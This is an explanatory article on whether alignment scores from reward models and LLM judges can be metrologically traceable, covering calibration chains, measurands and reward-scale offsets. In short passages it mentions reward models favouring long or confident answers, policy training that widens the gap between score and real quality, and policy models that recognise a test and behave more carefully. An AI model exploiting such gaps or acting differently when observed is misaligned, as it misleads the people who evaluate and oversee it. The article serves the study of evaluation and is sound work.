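# Metrological traceability for alignment scores based on reward models

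## Reward models, alignment scores and what traceability means

Developers of large language models want to know whether a model behaves as they intend, such as whether it follows instructions or declines to help with a serious crime. Human raters could grade its responses, but they are slow and expensive, and a developer may want grades for thousands of responses after every change to the model. So a second model often does the grading. The resulting number is an alignment score when a developer or researcher offers it as evidence of good behaviour.

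Metrology, the science of measurement, sets a standard for numbers that people rely on as evidence. A reading of 750 grams on a shop scale means the same thing to buyers and sellers in different towns because a series of documented calibrations connects the scale to the kilogram. Metrologists call such a result traceable. Few alignment scores are supported by a comparable series of calibrations.

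### How a reward model produces a number

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which is meant to be higher for better responses. Its builders train it on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt and a label marking the better one. The label comes from an annotator, who compares the responses without rating either on its own, or from another AI model.

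To get from comparisons to a number for each response, developers usually rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the rewards of the two responses, and P is the probability that an annotator prefers a. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If a's reward exceeds b's by 1, then exp(−1) is about 0.37 and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

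Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' choices in the dataset as probable as possible under the model. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.31 when the chosen response's reward is higher by 1 and 1.31 when it is lower by 1, so training over many pairs moves the rewards of chosen and rejected responses apart.

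The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. It also assumes that all annotators share one scale. If half of them prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, the best-fitting gap between a short and a long response is near zero, as it would be if every annotator had found the two equally good.

A judge is a general language model used for the same job. The evaluator gives it written instructions, often with a list of criteria, and asks it to grade a response from 1 to 10 or to choose between two. Its standard of quality comes from the wording of those instructions and what the model learned in its general training, so the evaluator doesn't need a set of preference pairs. The judge outputs text, and a program extracts the grade from it.

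The model under test is the policy model. Developers often train it to earn higher rewards, in which case the reward model is both a training target and a measuring instrument.

### Three numbers that get reported

The mean reward of a policy model is the average reward of its responses over a set of prompts. Its win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge or reward model prefers its response to another model's. The two measures can rank models differently even when one reward model scores the same responses. For example, if model A gets a reward of 1 on each of four prompts, while model B gets 0.5 on three of them and 5 on the fourth, B has the higher mean reward (about 1.6 against 1) but A has the higher win rate (75%).

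A reward model's accuracy on preference pairs is the share of pairs, kept out of training, on which it scores the response that annotators preferred higher than the other. An accuracy of 90% describes the reward model and gives no information about any particular policy model. It also gives little information about the size of rewards, since a reward model that scores every preferred response 0.01 higher has the same accuracy as one that scores every preferred response 3 higher. In metrology, "accuracy" means the closeness of a measured value to the true one, which high accuracy on preference pairs does not establish.

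### The definition of metrological traceability

Metrologists take their terms from the International Vocabulary of Metrology, or VIM. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a committee of eight international organisations, published the third edition in 2008 and reissued it with minor corrections in 2012. Entry 2.41, JCGM's *metrological traceability*, defines traceability as the property of a measurement result that is connected to a reference by a "documented unbroken chain of calibrations", each of which adds to the uncertainty. The same definition is used well beyond physics. NIST's *metrological traceability* entry, in a lexicon for forensic science, reproduces it word for word from a 2025 standard for toxicology laboratories.

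In *Metrological Traceability*, Possolo, Bruce and Watters of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) stress that only a *result* can be traceable, not an instrument or a laboratory. By that rule, a score obtained with a reward model can be traceable, but the model itself cannot.

The *reference* can be a unit, a test procedure or a material. In its entry on the value of a quantity, JCGM's *International vocabulary of metrology* (2012) gives an example of each. The mass of a body is 0.152 kg, where the reference is a unit. The hardness of a sample is 43.5 on the Rockwell C scale, where the reference is a test procedure. The concentration of a hormone in blood plasma is given in International Units, where the reference is a material that the World Health Organization supplies. The reference for an alignment score would have to be a procedure or material like these, because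 no physical unit of good behaviour exists.

*Calibration* has two steps in the full text of the vocabulary, which OIML, the International Organization of Legal Metrology, also publishes. One first establishes how an instrument's readings correspond to the known values of standards, with uncertainties on both sides, and then uses that relation to turn later readings into results. The same entry contains a warning against confusing calibration with adjustment, the act of altering an instrument so that it reads as desired. Training a reward model on preference pairs looks much more like adjustment. Testing its accuracy on further pairs resembles what the vocabulary calls verification, which means providing evidence that an item meets some requirement. A developer can do both with great care and still not have calibrated anything. (Machine-learning researchers also speak of "probability calibration",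 meaning that events to which a model gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, which is a separate idea.)

*Measurement uncertainty* is a number that describes the spread of values one could attribute to the measurand, the quantity one intends to measure, given the available information. Metrologists call it standard uncertainty when it is expressed as a standard deviation. Measurement uncertainty includes the scatter of repeated readings, doubt about the values of the standards, and doubt that arises because the measurand is vaguely defined. This last source is a serious problem for alignment, which is loosely specified.

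According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee agreed in January 2026 to send the final draft of the VIM's fourth edition to its member organisations for a six-month vote. The catalogue entry for the draft, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, gives the voting period as 21 April to 14 July 2026 and the status as "not published", so the 2012 text is the one to cite until the new edition appears. In the draft, traceability moves to entry 5.22. A new chapter covers nominal properties, whose values are categories without an order, and has its own entries for calibration and traceability. A judge's bare verdict that response A beat response B seems to fit better there than among the quantities.

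The committee also debated replacing the numerical definition of uncertainty with "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". About two thirds of the 450 people who answered a poll at a webinar in July 2025 favoured the change, but half also wanted more justification, and JCGM kept the old definition in the draft. NIST's quality manual already uses similar language about doubt, and NIST sometimes expresses uncertainty in words. When its chemists identified the plant species in a ginkgo reference material, they graded their confidence on a scale from "Ambiguous" to "Most Confident". This approach could help with alignment scores, since some doubts about them, such as whether annotators understood the question, do not take the form of a standard deviation.

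### From a shop scale to the kilogram

Since 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant. National laboratories realise this definition with instruments such as the Kibble balance, which balances an object's weight against an electromagnetic force. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) compares these experiments, and its recent work included a third consensus value of the kilogram. The traceability chain then runs from a national standard to a calibration laboratory's reference weight, an inspector's working weight and finally the scale on a shop counter.

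Each comparison in the chain adds its own error to the errors from the comparisons above it. When the errors are independent, the combined standard uncertainty is the square root of the sum of the squared standard uncertainties. The table uses round, illustrative figures for an object of about 1 kg.

| Link | Uncertainty this link adds | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| National standard | 0.03 mg | 0.03 mg |
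| Calibration laboratory's weight | 0.2 mg | 0.202 mg |
| Inspector's weight | 10 mg | 10.002 mg |
| Shop scale | 1,000 mg | 1,000.05 mg |

The total uncertainty can only grow along the chain, as OIML notes. Here nearly all of it comes from the last link, so a better national standard would barely help the shopper. Longer chains add more uncertainty. Possolo and colleagues explain that before the kilogram was redefined, laboratories needed many successive comparisons to get a traceable value for a very small mass, and the uncertainty rose in proportion to the number of comparisons. The new definition lets laboratories realise small masses directly and skip most of those steps.

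*Modelling Metrological Traceability* (2025), a paper from New Zealand's national measurement laboratory, describes how errors carry through a calibration, using the example of a balance with a constant offset. An inspector places a weight labelled 1,000 g on the balance, reads 1,003 g and infers an offset of 3 g. A bag of apples that later reads 752 g is therefore taken to weigh 749 g. But if the labelled weight really has a mass of 999.9 g, the offset is 3.1 g and the apples weigh 748.9 g. The error in the standard passes in full to the result for the apples, which also contains the random errors of the calibration reading and the final weighing. Averaging repeated weighings of the apples would reduce only the random error of the final weighing.

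Without a traceability chain, repeated readings show how much an instrument's results vary, but not how far their average is from the true value. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* cites metrologists who therefore hold that nobody can meaningfully evaluate uncertainty before establishing traceability.

### The same chain for an alignment score

A score from a reward model comes from a comparable chain. The chain starts with an idea of good behaviour, which somebody writes down as guidelines. Annotators apply the guidelines to pairs of responses, and the reward model is trained on their labels. An evaluator then runs the reward model on a policy model's responses and averages the scores. The right-hand column below describes common practice, which has exceptions.

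| Mass | Alignment score | Usual state of the calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of the kilogram | Written account of good behaviour | A text, with no agreed values attached |
| National standard | Responses with values from a careful reference panel | Usually missing |
| Laboratory's weight | Annotators who label the pairs | Sometimes a rate of agreement among themselves; no comparison with a reference panel |
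| Inspector's weight | The preference pairs | A dataset version; no uncertainty on the labels |
| Shop scale | Reward model | Accuracy on further pairs; no relation between rewards and reference values |
| Weighing the apples | Mean reward or win rate over a set of prompts | Error bars for the choice of prompts, in better reports |

The traceability chain is shorter with a judge model because it runs directly from the written criteria to the judge. It has no intermediate link to calibrate unless the evaluator compares the judge's grades with human grades.

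If a report gives an error bar, it covers only the uncertainty in the bottom row. That would be enough for the shop scale, because the bottom link contributes more uncertainty than all the others. Metrologists know this only because they have quantified the uncertainty of every link above it. Nobody has such figures for a typical alignment score, and the largest uncertainty may well be in a row that the error bar doesn't cover.

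Win rates show the problem in a simple form because a win rate is a count. Possolo and colleagues discuss a technician who finds 63 neutrophils, a type of immune cell, among 100 white blood cells. They regard tracing the 63 to the number one as trivial. The difficult part is the standard for what counts as a neutrophil, for which they suggest a varied collection of reference images with descriptions. They would also report the count as 63 give or take 8. Similarly, an evaluator who reports 63 wins in 100 comparisons can easily count the wins, but the result depends on what the judge counted as a win.

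Developers can reasonably reply that they mostly want to know whether one policy model is better than another, and that scoring both with the same reward model should cancel errors that are the same for every response. *Modelling Metrological Traceability* describes the equivalent case of two objects weighed on the same balance. The offset drops out of the difference between them, so the calibration weight seems not to matter. The paper explains that this result depends on assuming that the balance's only error is an offset. If the balance also read 2% high, every difference would be 2% wrong. Reward models can likewise err in ways that depend on the response. If one gives extra reward for length and one of the two policy models writes longer answers, the error affects the comparison. To rely on the cancellation, somebody has to show that the important errors are the same for every response.

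Comparing scores between organisations is even harder. In the vocabulary, results are metrologically comparable when they are traceable to the same reference. The distances from the Earth to the Moon and from Paris to London are comparable in this sense because both are traceable to the metre. Two companies that each report a mean reward from a private reward model have no common reference, so the difference between their scores is meaningless.

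The definition of traceability does not require a link to the International System of Units (SI). Possolo and colleagues accept that results for nominal properties, and for ordinal ones, which have an order but no meaningful differences, can be traceable to any reference that the relevant community recognises. Their example is the Mohs scale, which ranks a mineral's hardness by which of ten reference minerals it scratches. Laboratory accreditors are stricter. According to a JCGM note to the definition, the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation looks for an international or national standard, accredited competence and traceability to the SI. An alignment score could conceivably meet the definition one day and still fall well short of the accreditors' criteria.

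### Provenance, accuracy and fitness for purpose

In software, "traceability" usually means a record of where something came from, such as the dataset version, annotation company and exact code behind a reward model. JCGM distinguishes this from metrological traceability in another note, which lists sample, document, instrument and material traceability as terms for the history of an item. The note recommends using the full phrase "metrological traceability" wherever the two might be confused. Metrological traceability also needs records, because the definition requires a documented chain and an auditor needs something to inspect. But even a complete history doesn't make a score metrologically traceable if its scale was never calibrated.

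NIST's policy, in force since May 2019, makes the provider of a result responsible for supporting a claim of traceability and the user responsible for assessing it. According to Possolo and colleagues, the provider must document a clearly defined property, a complete description of the measuring system, a value with an evaluated uncertainty, and a full specification of the reference at the time of the comparison. The provider also needs a programme of checks on the condition of both the system and the reference. An evaluator who uses a reward model with public weights can describe the measuring system exactly, but most alignment scores would fail the requirements for the defined property and the reference.

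Even a complete file would not make a score good enough to act on. NIST's policy states that traceability alone does not guarantee fitness for purpose, because a particular use normally requires a small enough uncertainty, and traceability does not limit its size. The vocabulary adds that a traceable result may also contain mistakes. For example, two models could have fully traceable win rates of 54% and 51%, each with a standard uncertainty of 6 percentage points. Readers could follow the chain from end to end but still could not use the figures to choose between the models.

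A reward model might agree closely with careful human judgement even though no traceability chain exists to demonstrate it. Agreement on a test set does not supply that chain. According to NIST, a laboratory that measures a certified material and gets the certified value, within the uncertainty, has met only one of the requirements for traceability and has not shown that its results are fit for purpose. The same applies to high accuracy on a public set of preference pairs, which is weaker evidence still because the labels seldom have certified values.

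### Who has called for metrology in AI evaluation

Both academics and government have complained that AI evaluation lacks a basis in measurement. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, describes a field with little metrology and with results that mostly cannot be compared. Perrier argues that AI is hard to measure because attributes such as alignment and robustness overlap and lack firm definitions, systems change with further training, evaluators must infer most properties from indirect signs, and behaviour shifts with context. Perrier proposes a programme with three parts. The first is the representational theory of measurement, which sets out when numbers accurately represent relations such as "at least as capable as". The second is measure theory, the mathematics beneath probability, and the third is metrology joined with psychometrics, the measurement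 of mental traits through tests. The paper is an extended abstract that outlines this work without carrying it out, and it contains no worked calibration of any score.

In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, published by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Keller, Steed and Bergman list open questions about AI evaluation. They write that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurement is valid, and that some presentations of benchmark results omit error bars and other basic expressions of uncertainty. Their questions include how to identify and communicate sources of uncertainty, how to compare results from different evaluations, and what the best practices are for using and validating a language model as a judge. The list does not mention reward models, which raise the same difficulties and are also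 used to train the models they score.

The JCGM working group that writes the international guide to measurement uncertainty held a workshop on AI in November 2025, with presentations from four experts at national metrology institutes. The group's members concluded that the metrology and AI communities need a shared terminology, and that uncertainty matters when an AI system classifies things. A judge makes such a classification each time it picks a winner.

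## What an alignment score is supposed to measure

Entry 2.3 of the JCGM vocabulary defines the measurand as the quantity that someone *intends* to measure. The intention matters because an instrument often responds to something slightly different. In one of the entry's examples, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, but the rod is in a room at 23 °C. A careful measurement gives the length of the warm rod, which is slightly too long, so the metrologist has to correct it. The correction would be impossible if the specification left out the temperature.

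A chain of calibrations needs a measurand (the quantity being measured) because each calibration compares values of the same quantity. In the chain from the kilogram to a shop scale, every calibration compares masses. In the chain behind an alignment score, the quantity changes. The guidelines describe good behaviour, the annotators pick the response they like better, and the reward model's output corresponds to the probability of such a choice. Nobody can estimate the error at each step without first deciding which quantity the final score is meant to measure.

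Chemists face the same problem. In their laboratory guide *Metrological Traceability in Chemical Measurement*, Ellison and Williams (2019) advise analysts to state whether a figure is the amount of a substance they recovered from a sample or the total amount they believe the sample contained. The total may need a correction for incomplete recovery, and that correction is another measurement that needs to be traceable. Until analysts choose between the two, they don't know which calibrations the result needs.

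People who design tests of mental abilities use the term construct validity for how accurately a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. Keller and colleagues give the example of using a benchmark of accuracy on maths problems to support a claim about an AI system's mathematical reasoning. Claiming that a policy model is "better aligned" because its mean reward went up involves the same kind of inference.

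Even a statistic meant to check the instrument can measure something else. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-item checklists, then calculated KR-20, a standard coefficient of internal consistency, on 180 answers. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge, which was wrong on 4.72% of items, and 0.5231 for error-free marking. In simulations at the same error rate, changing only how widely the answers varied in quality moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. The 0.52 therefore mostly reflects a property of the answers rather than the judge's reliability.

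### Four possible measurands

Suppose a patient who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks a chatbot whether ibuprofen is safe for a headache. One response politely and confidently says yes, which is false because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. Another gives the correct warning, but hesitantly and clumsily. Of 100 raters without medical training, 70 prefer the false answer. A reward model scores the false answer 2.10 and the true one 1.25, a gap that corresponds to a 70% preference under the Bradley–Terry formula. Whether these scores are wrong depends on the measurand.

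| Measurand | What would make a score wrong | High score for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict of one fixed reward model | A mistake in running it, such as loading the wrong version or cutting off the response | Correct |
| Preferences of a specified group under specified instructions | The group would choose differently from what the score predicts | Correct for these raters, but probably wrong for pharmacists who check the facts |
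| Conformity with a written policy | The response breaks the policy and scores high, or follows it and scores low | Wrong if the policy requires accurate medical information |
| A disposition of the policy model that would show in deployment | The model behaves better or worse in use than the score indicates | Wrong if the developer offers it as evidence that patients will get safe advice |

If the measurand is the reward model's own output, the reward model cannot be biased. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) cites evidence that reward models may favour long or confident-sounding answers and may weight style above content, but under this measurand these tendencies do not count as errors.

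A measurand based on preferences has to specify who the raters are, what instructions they follow and whether they may look things up. Gehrmann notes that reward models and other automatic metrics already outperform non-expert raters in many cases. A reward model could predict a group's majority choice better than one member of the group does. But if the group's preferences are the measurand, the model cannot be more correct than the group as a whole. Claiming that it is more correct requires a different measurand, such as expert judgement.

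The obvious instrument for measuring conformity with a policy is a judge with the policy in its prompt. Gehrmann cites two studies in which the level of detail in a judge's instructions had little effect on its performance, which suggests that judges rely heavily on ideas of quality from their training. A useful check would include responses that most people like but the policy forbids, such as the false answer about ibuprofen, because a judge that ignored the policy could still get most of the easier cases right.

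A model's disposition to behave a certain way in deployment is closest to what the public wants to know, and it is the hardest to measure. Each answer is only one observation of that disposition, and the test itself may change the behaviour. JCGM describes a similar problem with a voltmeter that draws enough current to lower a battery's voltage. An engineer can correct the reading using the internal resistances of the battery and the meter, but an evaluator has no such formula for correcting the score of a policy model that recognises a test and behaves more carefully than usual.

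### Rockwell hardness and other procedure-defined quantities

Some measurands are defined only by an agreed procedure. In the Rockwell C test of a steel part's hardness, a machine presses a diamond cone into the surface with a small force, adds a much larger force for a set time, and then returns to the small force. The hardness is 100 minus one point for every 0.002 mm of lasting increase in depth, so an increase of 0.11 mm gives 100 − 55 = 45. A different cone or force would give a different number, and neither would be the part's "real" hardness.

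*Rockwell Hardness* (Low, Gettings and colleagues, 1999) explains that no other system can measure Rockwell hardness independently, yet manufacturers use it widely to control production and to accept or reject metal parts. JCGM's vocabulary entry *ordinal quantity* gives Rockwell C hardness as its first example and also includes a patient's rating of abdominal pain from zero to five. The ISO/IEC draft of the vocabulary's fourth edition still treats ordinal properties as measurable quantities.

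At the top of the traceability chain for Rockwell C hardness is an internationally agreed definition of the test. Before an international working group formed in 1999, according to Low, Germak and Herrmann (2010), in *Traceability of Industrial Rockwell, Brinell, Vickers and Knoop Hardness Measurements*, there was no clear link between the hardness standards of different countries or regions. They describe two routes from the definition to a factory's machine:

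- A laboratory can calibrate the machine's parts, such as its force and depth gauges, against SI units.
- It can test the whole machine on metal blocks of known hardness, whose values come from a better machine.

The blocks are more practical for factories, but a machine that reads correctly on one material or hardness level may be wrong on another. Errors in two parts of a machine can also cancel out on the blocks, so a machine with faulty parts passes and its user underestimates the uncertainty. NIST uses both routes. It certifies blocks with nominal hardnesses of 25, 45 and 63 using a machine whose force and depth measurements are traceable to the SI (Ahure Powell, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2026, *Certification Report for SRM 2810a, 2811a, and 2812a*).

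### Whether "score under reward model X, version Y" is traceable

An evaluator could define the measurand in the same way, as the score that version Y of reward model X gives under a fixed prompt format and fixed numerical settings. The definition of traceability does not rule this out, because it allows a procedure to be the reference.

The international committee for metrology in chemistry and biology sets four conditions for including a method-defined measurand in the international database of measurement capabilities (CCQM, 2019). Traceability in general does not require meeting these stricter conditions, but they help to show whether a procedure could be a reference for a whole field.

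CCQM requires the measurand to fall within its remit, so an alignment score would need a different body to oversee it. CCQM also requires international agreement on the method and does not accept methods agreed only at a national or regional level, so a reward model chosen by one company would not qualify.

CCQM also requires a reference that is stable over time and does not depend on a specific material. A frozen file of weights is very stable, and anyone with access can copy it exactly, but the procedure depends entirely on that file. A new training run with X's recipe would produce a somewhat different reward model, whereas a laboratory can build a hardness machine from the written definition. This dependence need not disqualify the file as a reference, since the kilogram was defined by a single metal cylinder until 2019 and still supported comparisons around the world.

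Finally, the method must be the highest reference in a calibration hierarchy, which in CCQM's view excludes routine tests and data-processing algorithms. Reward model X could take that position if evaluators agreed to calibrate reward models that need less compute against it. If everyone runs X itself, X has no lower-level models to calibrate, and the score is traceable to X only in a trivial sense.

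With this solution, the score may no longer measure anything people care about. For example, the Kjeldahl method measures nitrogen in food, and analysts convert the result to protein with a factor that depends on the type of food. CCQM rejects protein by this method as a measurand, partly because of the conversion factors, and recommends narrowing it to the amount of nitrogen. That is a sounder measurement, but buyers want protein. In 2008 Chinese dairy suppliers exploited the difference by adding melamine, a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical, to diluted milk. A nitrogen reading for that milk could be correct even though the milk was low in protein. Training a policy model to earn rewards from X can open a similar gap between the score and what people care about, without any intent to deceive.

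If "alignment" means only "score under X", then 2.10 is a correct result for the false answer about ibuprofen, but it is no longer evidence that the answer is safe. Rockwell hardness avoids this problem because engineers know from long experience how it relates to properties such as strength and wear. A developer would need comparable evidence about X, which traceability to X would not provide.

### The argument that alignment scores cannot be traceable

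Gehrmann, a researcher at Bloomberg, argues that reward models from different organisations are "inherently not comparable". With a premise from metrology, this becomes an argument against traceability:

1. Traceable results need a shared measurand.
2. A reward model for general training has to score many kinds of task, including whether the policy model was right to refuse a request. The correct score depends on the application and on its maker's policies, so the reward model encodes those policies.
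3. Organisations have different policies, so their reward models have different measurands and their scores are not comparable.
4. Alignment scores therefore cannot be traceable.

The definition of traceability requires a link to a stated reference, not a shared measurand. Two organisations can each trace their results to their own reference, although the results are not comparable without a common one. Ellison and Williams explain that a comparison becomes meaningful once both organisations calibrate their standards against a common standard. The value assigned to that standard can even be arbitrary, because if one result is *a* times the value and the other is *b* times it, their ratio is *a*/*b* whatever the value is. The lack of a shared measurand therefore does not make traceability impossible for procedure-defined quantities.

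The premise about policies is convincing for general-purpose reward models, since a children's education company and a security research firm may reasonably want different responses to a question about malware. It is much less convincing for a narrow measurand. Company policy does not affect whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin or whether a source article supports a summary. Gehrmann discusses reward models that score separate criteria and gives reasons to expect narrow instruments to do well.

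In one of Gehrmann's experiments, six general language models judged whether source articles supported their summaries. The models' correlations with human labels ranged from 0.42 to 0.50, against 0.59 for an older model trained specifically for the task, though the older model had the advantage of training on the same kind of human labels. In another experiment, a three-year-old translation metric with 550 million parameters picked the better of two English-to-Chinese translations 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, but it did worse than GPT-4o on translations into English. The results support using separate instruments for some attributes, but they do not show that specialised instruments are always better.

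Separate scores also need agreed definitions. Gehrmann points out that even "hallucination rate", how often a model makes things up, is defined in widely varying ways. Agreement between instruments can't replace a shared definition, because two judges can agree closely by making the same mistakes. In the summary experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict 89% of the time but matched the human labels only 70% and 74% of the time, respectively.

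Scores based on different policies may also be comparable because two instruments that work differently can still measure the same thing. Ellison and Williams note that laboratories usually define fat content as the mass of material extracted under set conditions, but a laboratory may estimate it spectroscopically if it shows that the results are equivalent. Similarly, evaluators could test two companies' reward models against one published policy. Each model would have errors relative to that policy, and some might be too large to correct, but both models would have the same measurand.

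When alignment is divided into attributes, a developer who wants one overall score has to decide how much a refusal counts against a factual error, and those weights make the score depend on the company's policy again. The argument therefore holds against comparing overall mean rewards from private reward models, but not against scores for narrow attributes with public definitions. Gehrmann's own recommendations include public standards and openness about the policies behind reward models, which would help create such definitions.

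### Disagreement about values

Even if every developer published its policies and adopted the same reward model, people would still disagree about which responses are good. Gehrmann cites research in which raters' culture and life experience led to drastically different preferences. On this view, even a careful definition cannot produce a measurand for alignment, because there is no single value for the measurement to approach.

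This objection is stronger than one based on ordinary disagreement between raters. If 80% of one community approve of a frank answer about assisted dying and 20% of another do, the average of 50% describes neither community. Adding an error bar of 30 percentage points would mislead readers further, because it would suggest that both communities were trying to report the same value and missed it.

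Metrologists manage with some competing references. CCQM notes that countries' oven methods for measuring moisture in grain vary widely in procedures and results, so national bodies set the reference method by law. A laboratory could test the same grain by two national methods and perhaps work out a conversion between them. But if two communities rank the same responses in opposite orders, no conversion could preserve both rankings.

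An evaluator can answer the objection by naming the group in the definition of the measurand. "The share of adults in Kenya who prefer response A after reading these instructions" is a clear measurand even if adults in Norway would choose differently, and a panel of Kenyan adults could provide reference values for it. The definition can also use a written policy instead of a group, since people can agree on whether a response follows a rule even if some of them dislike the rule. Someone still has to choose the group or the policy, and metrology cannot make that choice legitimate.

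Raters also disagree for reasons other than their values. The 70 people who preferred the false answer about ibuprofen may have cared as much about bleeding as the other 30 but not known the facts, and many would probably change their minds if they learned them. The objection rules out a single worldwide quantity called alignment, but not scores for factual accuracy, or for preferences and policies with a named source.

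### The gap between benchmarks and deployment

Developers often use scores from fixed tests to support claims about deployed systems. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write deployed behaviour as B = f(M, S, C), where M is the model's weights, S is the software and instructions around the model, and C is the context, including users and human oversight. They imagine two medical systems built on the same model. One passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model, while the other makes the model first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. If a patient forgot to mention taking warfarin, only the second system would be likely to find out before giving advice. A test of the weights alone cannot distinguish the two systems.

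To find out what existing benchmarks cover, the researchers had two trained coders from outside their team examine the papers and documentation for 16 of them, including RewardBench, which tests reward models on preference pairs. The coders gave each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 on eight properties that matter when people use a system, such as whether the benchmark scores how a model handles unclear requests. They agreed on 120 of the 128 scores. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.87.

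All 16 benchmarks scored 0 for verification support, which is whether the output helps a user check it. Fifteen scored 0 for user control over how the model reaches an answer. RewardBench scored 1 for conversations with several turns, 1 for realistic workflow and 0 for the other six properties. Using data from real users did not guarantee better coverage. Chatbot Arena, where people vote between responses, scored 4 out of 16, while Arena-Hard, built from selected Chatbot Arena prompts, scored 1.

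The 16 out of 16 result is a little less solid than it looks. When the coders disagreed, the researchers usually settled on the lower score. They call this conservative, but a lower score favours the claim that something is missing. One coder gave the benchmark HELM a 1 for verification support, and the final score was 0. Three of the eight properties also come from earlier work by the same research group, and the researchers accept that a different list of properties would have produced a different audit. Still, changing one score from 0 to 1 would hardly change the overall picture.

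The audit shows what benchmarks leave out, but not whether the omissions matter. An experiment tested this by running three models with four different sets of system instructions on medical, legal and technical questions, which produced 180 transcripts. Coders who did not know which instructions the model had received scored the transcripts on three of the eight properties. Instructions to state uncertainties and assumptions and to suggest checks raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for verification support from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o scored 0.33 with all four sets of instructions, and Llama 4 Scout's scores did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The effect of the system instructions S therefore depends on the model M, and an evaluator cannot measure it on one model and apply the result to another. The experiment had no real users and only 12 transcripts with unclear requests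 for each combination of model and instructions, so it does not show how large the gap is in practice.

Defenders of fixed tests can reply that they are cheap, repeatable and comparable between laboratories, while every deployment is different. Vishwarupe and colleagues agree that comparability matters and propose preserving it by testing models inside standard sets of instructions. They also want developers to replace single scores with an "alignment profile" that lists the configurations the evidence covers. A deployment claim would then be reported with its test conditions, as the length of a steel rod is reported with its temperature. The profile would not provide a way to correct a result from the test configuration for use in another one, and Keller and colleagues list as an open question how well tests before deployment predict what happens afterwards.

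## The zero and the unit of a reward score

A temperature of 20 °C means the same in a kitchen as in a laboratory because the Celsius scale has an agreed zero and unit. A reward of 2.10 has neither, because its zero is arbitrary and preference pairs fix its unit only relative to the raters who labelled them. An evaluator therefore can't read a single reward as an amount of the measurand, even if they have defined the measurand carefully.

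### Adding a constant to one prompt

Write r(x, y) for the reward of response y to prompt x, and let r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x), where c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt. For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

r′(x, a) − r′(x, b) = [r(x, a) + c(x)] − [r(x, b) + c(x)] = r(x, a) − r(x, b).

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only this difference, so r and r′ give every preference pair the same probability, and training on pairs does not favour either one. The scale therefore has a separate arbitrary zero for every prompt, like thermometers in different rooms, each with its own unknown offset.

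Suppose policy models A and B each answer a question about a drug and write a poem, and two reward models score the responses. The reward models agree on every preference probability, but the second model's reward for every poem is 3 higher than the first's.

| | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, drug question | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A, poem | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| B, drug question | 1.0 | 1.0 |
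| B, poem | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| A's mean minus B's mean, both prompts | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Responses above a threshold of 1.5 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| A on the drug question minus B on the poem | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The difference between the means stays the same because the extra 3 affects both equally. Absolute thresholds become unreliable, as do comparisons in which one developer tests on drug questions and the other on poems. Comparisons across reward models are also unreliable. A has a mean of 1.25 under reward model 1 and B has a mean of 2.5 under reward model 2, so B looks better even though A scores higher than B under each reward model.

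### How much scores vary between prompts in practice

The algebra permits any offsets, but real reward models may have fairly sensible ones. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) examined this in *Poolwise* with six open reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on preference pairs and three on ratings. (Training on ratings does constrain the offset, since a shift moves the rewards away from the ratings they should match.) The models scored responses from HelpSteer and HelpSteer2, two public datasets in which people rated helpfulness from 0 to 4.

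For each set of scores, the researchers estimated the share of the variance that lies between prompts. A share near 0 means prompts hardly differ in their average score, and a share of 1 means all responses to the same prompt get the same score.

| Source of the scores | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| Six reward models | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.34 to 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 0.60 | 0.46 |
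| Claude Haiku 5.5 as judge | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The estimate of −0.01 is indistinguishable from zero. The models' scores depend on the prompt far more than the human ratings do, though some of the gap on HelpSteer comes from noise. Only one annotator rated each HelpSteer response, and random error lowers the share for the human ratings. Correcting for this error raises the 0.26 to somewhere between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on how reliable one assumes the annotators were.

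Modrzejewski and Radzikowski looked for the source of the variation by keeping each response and replacing its prompt. The substitutes included a fixed instruction such as "Please respond.", four random prompts from the dataset, prompts with similar wording or length, related tasks and paraphrases. On HelpSteer2, the random prompts lowered the six models' scores by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations on average, so the scores depend on whether the response fits the prompt.

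With the fixed instruction as the prompt everywhere, c(x) is a single constant, yet responses still clustered by the prompt they were originally written for, with shares of 0.44 to 0.59. Much of the clustering must therefore come from the responses themselves, which resemble others written for the same prompt. But the clustering was no longer informative about human ratings. Across HelpSteer prompts, the correlation between a model's mean score and the mean human rating was between −0.03 and 0.15, down from between 0.40 and 0.58.

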